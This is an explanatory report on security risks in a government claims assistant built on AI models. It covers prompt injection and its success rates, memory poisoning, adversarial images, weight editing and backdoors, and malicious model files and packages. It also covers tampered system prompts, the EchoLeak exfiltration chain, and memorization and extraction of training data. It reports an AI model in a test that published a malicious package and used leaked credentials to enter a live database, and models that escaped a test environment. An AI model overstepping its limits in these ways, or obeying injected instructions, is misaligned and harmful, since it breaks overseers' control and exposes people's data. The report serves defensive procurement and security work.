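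The harm an injection can do depends on the agent's permissions. If the claims assistant can only read one claim and draft a reply, the worst result is a bad draft. If it can also search every claimant's file and send messages, an injection could make it send another claimant's address outside the agency. EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, similarly let an email trigger a leak of internal data. If the assistant can change payment details, it could send someone's benefits to the attacker. The injected text might be equally simple in each case.

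### How often injection succeeds

Measured attack success rates range from almost zero to more than half, depending on the model, the task, the attacker's skill and the number of tries. Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed results. The figures below are for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026.

| Task | Attacker | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
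| Mixed tasks, 37 scenarios | Fixed attacks that had worked on several other models | 0.1% after one try, 1.0% after 15 | Not reported |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adaptive attacker trained on the same scenarios, 200 tries at each | 56.9% of tries, 38 scenarios | 12.8% of tries, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen, 14 scenarios | Adaptive attacker, 200 tries at each | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of tries, 2 scenarios |
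| Web browsing, 110 scenarios | Attacks developed against an older model, 10 tries at each | 2.6% of tries, 10 scenarios | 0% |

The first row is the most useful for comparing suppliers. The security firm Gray Swan ran the test, which it built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. Within 15 tries, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a developer other than Fable 5.1's, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. Gray Swan tested rival models through their public services, which may have had extra protections. On tasks where the model used tools such as email or a database, which are the closest to the claims assistant's work, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 tries.

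The coding result looks alarming by comparison, but every successful attack came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic's filter for cyberattack requests triggers, Opus 4.8 answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the coding test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. An agency that chose a model for its resistance to injection could thus be getting some of its answers from a less resistant one.

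Anthropic calls the coding attacker highly permissive because it had trained on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers rarely know the target system that well, and repeated failures may expose them. But Anthropic also acknowledges that a list of known attacks is too easy a test, because a model can block familiar patterns and still fail against a new one. The number of attacks in a vendor's test is no guide either. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and a large collection may be one attack repeated many times.

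Resistance to prompt injection has improved quickly. Strong attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers working through the screen broke Opus 4.6 without safeguards 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. Seven months later, the comparable figure for Fable 5.1 was two of 14 scenarios, though the tests were not identical. Even so, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, The Decoder reported.

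Published figures also go out of date quickly, and many suppliers publish few. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on November 9, ten weeks after the system card. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5 and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

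The safeguards in the table work outside the main model. One inspects incoming material for text that looks like an injected instruction. Another, which Anthropic used in the browsing test, checks the agent's actions before they run. Both are trained classifiers and can make mistakes. Microsoft's stricter approach, FIDES, uses information flow control to block indirect injection deterministically, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In such a system, ordinary software tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules to it. For example, once the assistant has read a claimant's upload, a rule might prevent it from sending anything outside the agency until a person approves. Injected text cannot override such a rule, but the rule also blocks some legitimate work.

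### Poisoned memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions so that users need not repeat themselves. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process in two steps. After session t, the system updates its memory from the old memory and a record of everything that happened in the session:

new memory = U(old memory, record of session t)

Before the next session, the agent searches its memory for notes relevant to the new request and gives them to the model. The notes can draw on anything the agent read, so an injected instruction can be stored in one session and return in another. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies these delayed attacks, in which the attacker never touches the memory store directly. In the claims assistant, a document uploaded in March might leave a note that a certain clinic's records need no further checks. A caseworker handling a different claim in June, long after the March file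 was closed, would see only the assistant's recommendation.

It is hard to say how likely this is in practice. One earlier attack got its false notes into memory more than 95% of the time and then succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the test conditions as largely idealized. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), another attack worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. Defenses are immature. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing protections against prompt injection only partly cover memory attacks. It also found that letting agents save and recall notes freely helps them with long tasks but gives attackers more openings. An agency can avoid most of the problem by turning memory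 off, or by keeping a separate memory for each claim and deleting it when the claim closes.

### Altered images

Agencies also use classifiers, models that sort an input into categories, such as whose face is in a photograph or what kind of form someone has scanned. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. If x is the original image and δ (delta) is the alteration, the attacker looks for

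x′ = x + δ, where no pixel changes by more than ε, and the classifier's answer for x′ differs from its answer for x

The limit ε (epsilon) can be so small that a person sees no difference. Suppose a classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Changing one pixel by ε barely moves the score. But a photograph of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 pixels, and an attacker who changes each one by ε in the direction that hurts the correct answer moves the score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. Real classifiers are more complicated, but much the same thing happens. The attacker finds the right directions with the calculation that developers use in training, but keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss.

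Travelers at an airport checkpoint can change what the camera captures by what they wear, even though they can't edit the image itself. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames designed to fool a face recognition system. In one test, the system identified a male researcher wearing them as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of images. The researchers had full access to the model, which was trained to recognize only a small set of people, and they worked indoors under steady light. A checkpoint is harder to fool, partly because an officer can ask a traveler to remove conspicuous glasses.

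Uploaded documents are easier to attack because the claimant supplies the file, controls every pixel and can make changes too faint for a caseworker to notice. An attacker who lacks the agency's model can practice on a similar one, since adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. If the integrator used an open-weight model, the attacker can download it. The usual defense is to include altered examples in the training data, but this tends to reduce accuracy somewhat on normal images and protects mainly against the kinds of alteration the developer included. For important decisions, checking the classifier's result against a separate record, such as the form number the claimant selected, may be cheaper and more dependable.

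### What the agency controls

The agency can decide which sources the assistant searches. Limiting the index to the agency's own published policy excludes web pages posted by Pravda or anyone else outside the agency. *ShieldRAG* (2026) treats open or weakly governed sources, which accept documents from outside contributors, as the realistic route for poisoning. The integrator can also store claimants' files apart from the policy index, so that a passage from one person's upload is never retrieved as policy for someone else's claim.

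Permission to change the index deserves the same care as permission to change payment records. If every change needs a second employee's approval, a single insider or stolen password is not enough to plant a document. If the agency also keeps every past version and records who made each change, it can work out which drafts relied on a bad passage and remove the passage within minutes, which is faster than any remedy for poisoned training data.

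The agency also decides what the assistant may do without approval. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that software check every action against the signed-in user's authority, and that a person approve payments, data exports, changes to access rights and anything destructive. If a caseworker can open 40 claims, the assistant working for that caseworker should be unable to open any others, whatever instructions a document contains. A caseworker who has to approve 200 actions a day will probably stop reading them, so it makes sense to reserve approval for actions that are hard to undo. The integrator can build all of these limits into its own software, and the agency can require them in the contract without the model developer's agreement.

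## How models and software are altered before they reach an agency

The attacks described so far work through text that a model learns from or reads. An attacker can also alter the finished model, or the software that runs it, before they reach the agency. Suppose the claims assistant's integrator chooses an open-weight model. The developer uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing models. The integrator downloads them, installs free software to run them, fine-tunes the model on the agency's letters, writes its standing instructions and loads everything onto a cloud server. An attacker can exploit each of these steps, and some of the attacks require only a free account.

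### Edited weights

Someone who can write to the file of weights can change a single fact in a model without retraining it. Kevin Meng and colleagues published one method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats part of the model as a lookup table. One layer holds a grid of weights, W. Multiplying W by a vector k that represents a subject gives a vector v that carries what the model associates with that subject. To attach a new fact v* to the subject k*, the editor replaces W with

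W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ

and chooses the vector u so that u·k* equals 1 while u·k stays close to 0 for other subjects. Multiplying W′ by k* then gives exactly v*, and the results for other subjects barely change.

In 2023 the startup Mithril Security used this method to make an open-weight model name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. The edited copy scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on a standard benchmark. In *BadEdit* (2024), Yanzhou Li and colleagues used editing to plant a backdoor with 15 examples, far fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining.

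The hard part for an attacker is getting access to the copy that the integrator will use. An outsider has to break into the developer, the platform, the integrator or the cloud account, but an insider at any of them may already have permission to alter it. Anyone can edit a copy of an open-weight model, but they then have to get the integrator to download it. Editing or retraining can also remove a model's safety training. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) puts the cost of removing it from a leading Chinese open-weight model at a few thousand dollars in computing.

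### Files that run code, and misleading names

Python, the language of most AI software, has an old serialization format called pickle, which saves a program's data as a file of instructions for rebuilding it. Those instructions can call almost any function on the computer, so an attacker can publish a model file that runs the attacker's program as soon as someone loads it. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face. Their makers had damaged the files so that the platform's scanner failed to flag them, but Python still ran the malicious part before it reached the damage. Hugging Face removed both models within a day of the report.

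A newer format, safetensors, holds only numbers and labels, so an integrator can close this route by accepting only that format. The format does not protect against edited weights. Some models also come with their own Python code, which the integrator has to inspect separately.

An attacker can also upload an altered model under a name that looks like a trusted developer's. Mithril Security uploaded its edited model under the name of the original developer, EleutherAI, with one letter missing. In September 2025, researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed that an attacker can also take over a developer's exact name. When a developer deletes its Hugging Face account, someone else can register the old name and upload a different model, and any software that fetches the model by name will download the replacement. The researchers used this method to get their own files into model catalogs run by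 Google and Microsoft.

An intruder with write access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting platform, could replace many models at once. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and entered those systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic's summary mentions no altered model files.

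### Compromised software packages

The best-documented recent attacks involve ordinary software. LiteLLM is a free Python package that lets a program use many companies' language models through one connection, so an integrator might well build the claims assistant on it. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* reports that these versions stole passwords, access keys and cloud data, and that developers download the package about 97 million times a month. That average rate implies roughly 90,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 400,000 in three hours, though many would be of older, clean versions. Comparitech's figure of 500,000 stolen credentials is unconfirmed.

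Accounts differ on how long the attack lasted. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360, a security company, says PyPI blocked them at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload at 10:39. According to its timeline, outside researchers discovered the attack at 11:48 because a mistake in the malware made it copy itself until their computer crashed, so malware without that mistake could have stayed available longer.

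The attackers may have reached LiteLLM indirectly. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that began five days earlier with Trivy, a tool developers use to scan their software for security flaws. Such a scanner often runs on the same machines that publish new releases, and may be able to access the passwords used for publishing. For the claims assistant, a stolen cloud key could be worse than the malicious package, because the attacker might use it to read claimants' files, change the policy index or replace the weights.

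An AI model carried out another package attack during a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5, assigned to break into a fictional company, found a document saying that a user there regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI. The evaluators had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model created an account and published a malicious package under the name. Fifteen outside computers installed it, all probably run by security companies that scan new packages. One leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

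PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic did not find the incident until July 24, a day after it began reviewing 141,006 old test runs. The earliest run that caused an incident dated from April. Anthropic had reached two affected organizations by July 30, and neither had noticed anything. It at first blamed mainly the misconfiguration, but in September it judged the model's behavior misaligned because the model had dismissed strong evidence that the internet was real. An integrator's setup instructions can create the same opening if they name an internal package that nobody has registered publicly. Such an attack does not require a misconfigured test, either. The security firm StepSecurity describes an AI-powered bot that compromised at least five major software projects in February 2026 and took full control of one project's repository.

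### Altered instructions and safety settings

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions an operator gives a model. It is usually a short text file, and anyone with write access to where it is stored can change it without any knowledge of AI.

In July 2025 an outsider got a malicious prompt into Amazon Q, a coding assistant, by submitting a change to its public code. The prompt instructed the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon shipped the prompt on July 17 in an extension with more than 900,000 installations, and withdrew that version about a week later after researchers warned about it. Amazon said that an error in the code had kept the prompt from running. In May 2025 someone at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without authorization, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. Users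 noticed within hours. xAI later received one of the Defense Department's four agreements with AI companies.

Users caught the Grok change because it was conspicuous. An instruction to treat one clinic's records as already verified would affect few of the claims assistant's drafts, and those would look normal. Safety settings are just as easy to alter. Without changing the model's weights, an administrator could turn off the filter that checks uploads for injected instructions, or remove the approval step before the assistant sends a letter. The integrator can guard against this by keeping prompts and settings under the same controls as its code, with a second person approving each change.

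### What hashes and signatures prove

A cryptographic hash, the short code that changes whenever a file changes, lets the integrator check that its download matches the developer's original. SHA-256, a common type, produces one of 2²⁵⁶ possible codes, so nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. But an attacker who replaces a file on a download page can often replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one. For the claims assistant, the process would run as follows:

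1. The developer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights and settings, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The developer uses its private key to compute a signature from the manifest.
3. The integrator downloads the files, computes their hashes again and compares them with the manifest.
4. The integrator checks the signature with the developer's public key, which it should get from somewhere other than the download page.

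Step 3 fails if someone has changed even one weight. If the attacker has also changed the manifest to match, step 4 fails, unless they have stolen the private key or tricked the integrator into trusting a false public key. Free tools for signing models exist, including the Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing software, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025.

The integrator then fine-tunes the model, which changes the weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Compressing the weights to run on cheaper hardware also breaks the match. The integrator therefore has to sign its own version and record which original model and which letters it used. The cloud server should check the new signature every time it loads the model. Otherwise, the developer's signature protects only the download, and someone with access to the cloud account can edit the fine-tuned weights unnoticed.

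A valid signature shows that the files are the ones the signer approved but, like a hash, it can't show whether they were compromised before that. A developer that unknowingly trained on poisoned documents will sign a backdoored model, and every later check will pass. Similarly, if attackers control a software release process, the official hash will match the malicious file. After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) listed SHA-256 hashes for releases that its team had audited. These are more useful than a hash computed automatically at upload because someone examined the contents first. An integrator that had already fixed its software to an older version and hash would not have installed the malicious release.

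| Alteration | Access the attacker needs | Whether checking the model's signature catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | Write access to the stored model | Yes, if the edit came after signing |
| Model file that runs code | An account on a sharing platform | Yes, if the integrator accepts only developers it trusts |
| Look-alike or reused name | An account on a sharing platform | Yes, if the integrator checks who signed |
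| Compromised package | The publisher's credentials, or an unclaimed name | No, because packages need their own checks |
| Altered prompt or safety setting | Write access to the operator's settings | Only if the signed files include it |
| Change to a hosted model | Access to the provider's systems | No, because the customer receives no files |

### Provider updates

The last row of the table matters most for agencies that buy AI as a service. If the claims assistant uses a model on the developer's servers, neither the integrator nor the agency has a model file to hash. The developer can replace the weights, the system prompt or the filters around the model, which may change the assistant's drafts overnight without any attack.

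On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and accidentally made it much more flattering. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, after many users complained.

Frequent updates make tampering harder to detect. For example, the integrator might run the same 200 sample claims through the model every week and compare the drafts. After an update, many drafts will differ in wording and a few in substance. If an attacker altered the model that same week, the integrator would probably attribute the differences to the update. A backdoor might not show up, because the sample claims are unlikely to contain its trigger.

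Many providers let customers choose a dated version and keep using it until the provider retires it. This makes the comparison much more informative, since an unexplained change in a supposedly fixed model is a reason to ask questions. The customer still has to trust the provider about which version is running, and the filters around the model may change even if the model doesn't. An agency that postpones updates for a year may also be keeping a model that is much weaker against prompt injection, because resistance to it has improved so quickly.

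### Chinese open-weight models

An integrator that runs an open-weight model on its own servers avoids surprise updates and can check the files at any time. But many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which raises the question of what their developers might have built into them.

The US government's main public evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat a model's safety training, the same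 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Later results were more mixed. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against another Chinese model. When an automated system kept refining the attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. Resistance to hijacking therefore varies among Chinese models, and an agency should look at results for the exact model it is considering. It should also check which version was tested and where it ran, because CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the developer's hosted service might give different results.

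Other evaluations dealt mostly with capability. In its report on DeepSeek V4, CAISI put the best Chinese models about eight months behind the American frontier, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking skills. None of these publications reports finding a backdoor, but this is weak reassurance because the benchmarks listed for GLM-5.2 include no test for one, and it is doubtful that any test could reliably find one. CAISI has since changed its name, and its tasks include assessing foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behavior, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

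The strongest grounds for suspicion come from tests in which models wrote worse code for some customers than for others. The consulting firm Booz Allen gave four Chinese models and one American model identical programming tasks and varied only the description of who was asking. *What's in America's Code?* (Booz Allen, 2026) reports that the vulnerability score of code from Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose 130% when the request mentioned the US government. Scores for two other Chinese models rose 20% and 5%, the score for Kimi K2.5 did not rise, and the score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell 18%. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that code from Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defense contractor, though the two measures may not be comparable.

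Deliberate sabotage would produce this pattern, but an accident of training could too. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent and calls its results a snapshot from a single experiment. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI testing to the government and recommends banning these models. In 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found a similar effect in DeepSeek-R1, which normally wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time but did so 27% of the time when the request mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Intent matters less to an agency than to a prosecutor, because the flawed code is equally exploitable either way. No one has shown that a Chinese developer has deliberately put a backdoor into a released model.

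Chinese models are hard to avoid because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, rename it and build it into another product. The House Committee on Homeland Security found such derivatives difficult to trace. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) describes Cisco research showing that a country-of-origin label can hide which models a product is derived from. An American company's name on a product doesn't establish where its weights came from, so restrictions on foreign models depend on suppliers knowing and disclosing the weights' origin.

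Some buyers hope to make these models safe by running them on their own machines, which EU agencies were testing in October 2026 (Ofonagoro, 2026, *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*). This removes one exposure risk, because caseworkers' questions and claimants' files no longer pass through the developer's servers, and the weights are only numbers that cannot send data anywhere by themselves. But any backdoor is part of the weights, so it still responds to its trigger wherever the model runs.

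Local control can still limit the damage. Hu and colleagues built backdoored agents that tried to download and run a program from an attacker's website. The download would fail on a server with no internet access, but the claims assistant would still recommend approval there whenever a particular clinic's name appeared.

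## How government data and models are exposed

An AI system can expose an agency's data even when it works as designed. The claims assistant handles names, diagnoses and payment details, and copies of them can end up in the provider's logs, the integrator's training set and the model's weights. Employees also expose some files by pasting them into chatbots that the agency never bought.

### Staff uploads to public tools

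The best-known federal case involves the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks. Its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025, according to a Politico report of January 27, 2026, summarized in TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026). The documents were unclassified but marked "for official use only." CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but Gottumukkala had asked for an exception soon after he arrived in May.

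Accounts of the timing differ. Officials told Politico that security sensors raised several alerts in the first week of August. CISA said Gottumukkala last used ChatGPT in mid-July under a temporary exception, and told MeriTalk that this use was "with DHS controls in place." If both accounts are right, the alerts came about two weeks after he last used it.

DHS reviewed whether the uploads had caused damage, but its conclusions were unclear when the uploads were first reported. On February 5 Senator Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to Gottumukkala asking for the documents, the review's findings and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the files. Three weeks later DHS moved Gottumukkala to a job at its headquarters. Cybersecurity Dive lists the uploads among several controversies during his tenure, so the move may not have been a penalty for them.

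The files went to OpenAI, which may use public ChatGPT conversations to improve its models. There is no public evidence that another user saw them. A clause in the claims assistant's contract would not have helped, because it does not cover a tool that an employee uses under the terms offered to the public. Blocking public tools works better if staff have an approved alternative, such as DHSChat, which keeps what they type inside federal networks. Exempting senior officials weakens a block because their files are likely to be the most sensitive.

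### What a model memorizes

If a provider trains its next model on users' conversations, the training data might include a claimant's phone number. A model can predict most of an ordinary sentence from general patterns in English, but those patterns don't help it predict a phone number. Training can reduce the model's error on the number only by storing it in the weights, which researchers call memorization. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce what it memorized.

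The usual test for memorization gives a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, depending on the model and the method. A match doesn't prove memorization, since a model may copy text from the prompt or produce text that is easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the result with results for similar text that wasn't in the training data.

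Commercial safeguards reduce the extraction of training data but don't prevent it. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* nearly word for word after the researchers bypassed its safety training. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% with no bypass. GPT-4.1 reproduced 4%. Most of the experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. A claimant's letter may be harder to extract than a famous novel, because the novel appears all over the web and the letter might appear in the training data only once.

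Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, measured how repetition affects memorization. They inserted biographies and other texts into pretraining data up to 256 times and trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger dataset memorized a text less. Memorization thus depended on a text's share of the data, whereas the success of the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted depended on the number of poisoned documents. Models also forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and retained more of those that appeared in the last quarter.

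Both results suggest that fine-tuning is a greater risk for an agency than a provider training its next model on an uploaded file. The provider would mix that file with trillions of other tokens, while the claims assistant's integrator trains on a small dataset made up entirely of agency letters, in the last stage of training.

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether an attacker could extract personal details from the fine-tuning data of four small models. They added email addresses and phone numbers to the data between one and 50 times each. The attacker could only query the model but knew the text that came just before each detail. The attacker almost never recovered details that appeared once. When details appeared ten times, the attacker recovered 88.1% of them from one model, 64.4% from another and almost none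 from a third.

A claimant who gets a letter every month appears 48 times in four years of agency letters. Removing duplicates would not help much, because each letter is different, and Wei and colleagues recovered personal details even when every copy was worded differently. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that models also memorize details that appear only in the input. If the integrator trains the assistant on pairs of claim files and replies, the assistant may memorize a diagnosis that no letter mentions. Anyone who can question the assistant might then recover that diagnosis, including a caseworker with no right to open the claim.

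The main technical defense is differential privacy. During training, software limits how far any one example can move the weights and adds random noise. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible models, this guarantees that

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

When ε and δ are small, nobody can learn much about one example from the finished model. Noor and colleagues mainly used ε = 5, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of about 148. The guarantee also weakens for a person who appears in many examples. In practice the protection was much better than the guarantee, and none of 9,600 extraction tests recovered a detail, but the models became less accurate.

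| Model | Copies at which at least half the details leaked, without protection | Accuracy at sorting news stories, without and with differential privacy | Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 10 | 90%, 78% | 79%, 47% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10 | 90%, 83% | 87%, 74% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 50 | 90%, 75% | 75%, 58% |
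| VaultGemma, 1 billion | More than 50 | 89%, 48% | 54%, 32% |

The last figure is about what guessing would give, since the test has three possible answers. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise kept the models accurate, but it often only delayed the leaks. At 50 copies, it increased them for Gemma 3. Larger models may behave differently. For the claims assistant, it would probably be cheaper to strip names, numbers and addresses from the letters before fine-tuning and have the assistant look them up in the case system when it needs them.

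### Why deleting a file leaves the weights unchanged

When a provider deletes a file, it removes the stored copy but not the file's effect on a model already trained on it. That effect is spread across a huge number of weights that also encode other text, and no index shows which weights to change. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the file.

Unlearning, a cheaper alternative, usually means training the model further to make the private answers unlikely. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five such methods on a model that had memorized details of 400 invented people. After one method, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, but the method had only moved the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. The researchers recovered up to 97%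 of the postcodes by picking the least likely letter or digit at each step.

That attack needs the model's internal scores, which someone who stole the weights would have but an ordinary customer would not. Prompts alone may sometimes be enough. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) warns that good results on standard unlearning tests create a false sense of security, because the tests don't measure what adversarial prompts can recover. Wei and colleagues tried three other methods, and none removed the chosen texts without also damaging similar ones the model was supposed to keep. A ban on training on an agency's data therefore protects the agency much better than a right to have the data deleted afterwards.

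### Logs, support staff and shared machines

A provider that never trains on government data may still store it. Providers often log prompts and answers so that engineers can fix faults and safety teams can catch misuse, and an employee may read a conversation that a filter has flagged. These logs can leak. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries, some containing chat histories. Bugs in shared software can also expose data. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

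A court order can also prevent a provider from deleting logs on schedule. In May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero-retention agreements.

Support staff can be a risk even in clouds built for government. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. American "digital escorts" entered the engineers' commands but often lacked the expertise to judge them. Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report. No one has publicly shown that data leaked.

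An attacker with a password or access key has a simpler way in. In 2026 a public code repository exposed CISA's keys to Amazon's government cloud, along with internal data, as Maundrill (2026) reports in *CISA Details Incident Response to Exposed AWS GovCloud Keys*. That case did not involve AI, but the same kind of key protects the claims assistant's logs.

Under zero data retention, the provider discards each prompt and answer once it has responded, so it has no record to search if someone misuses the model. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combines zero retention with automated monitoring for misuse. An agency would still need to ask what the monitoring system keeps when it flags something, and what the integrator writes to its own logs.

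### EchoLeak

An attacker can also make an assistant send data out through prompt injection. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official identifier CVE-2025-32711, is the best-documented example. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack in four stages:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a normal business request, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
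2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Following the email's instructions, Copilot writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes confidential details. Microsoft's link filter misses it.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. It blocks unfamiliar websites, but the address goes through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which passes the request, and the details in it, to the attacker's server.

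The employee clicks nothing and sees at most a broken image. The attacker can get anything that Copilot retrieves for that employee.

The security firm Aim Security found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Only researchers are known to have carried out the attack, and Microsoft found no evidence of victims. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate it when they describe EchoLeak as the first known case of attackers using prompt injection to steal data from a working product.

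Similar flaws keep appearing. ShadowLeak, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025, let an attacker use an email to make ChatGPT's research agent send out the contents of a user's inbox. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network monitoring could have missed it. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, which was less severe because it required user action.

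EchoLeak got past the injection filter, the link filter and the list of approved websites, so adding another filter is not very reassuring. It would be more effective to exclude outside email when an assistant answers questions about internal files, and to stop its answers from loading anything from the internet. Both measures make an assistant somewhat less convenient. An agency that buys Copilot can use only the settings Microsoft offers, but the claims assistant's integrator could build in both measures from the start.

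### The Cathedral intrusion

A supplier can also be breached through software it buys from another company. In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup with roots in the Department of Government Efficiency, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed limited access. The agents got in through flaws in outside business software.

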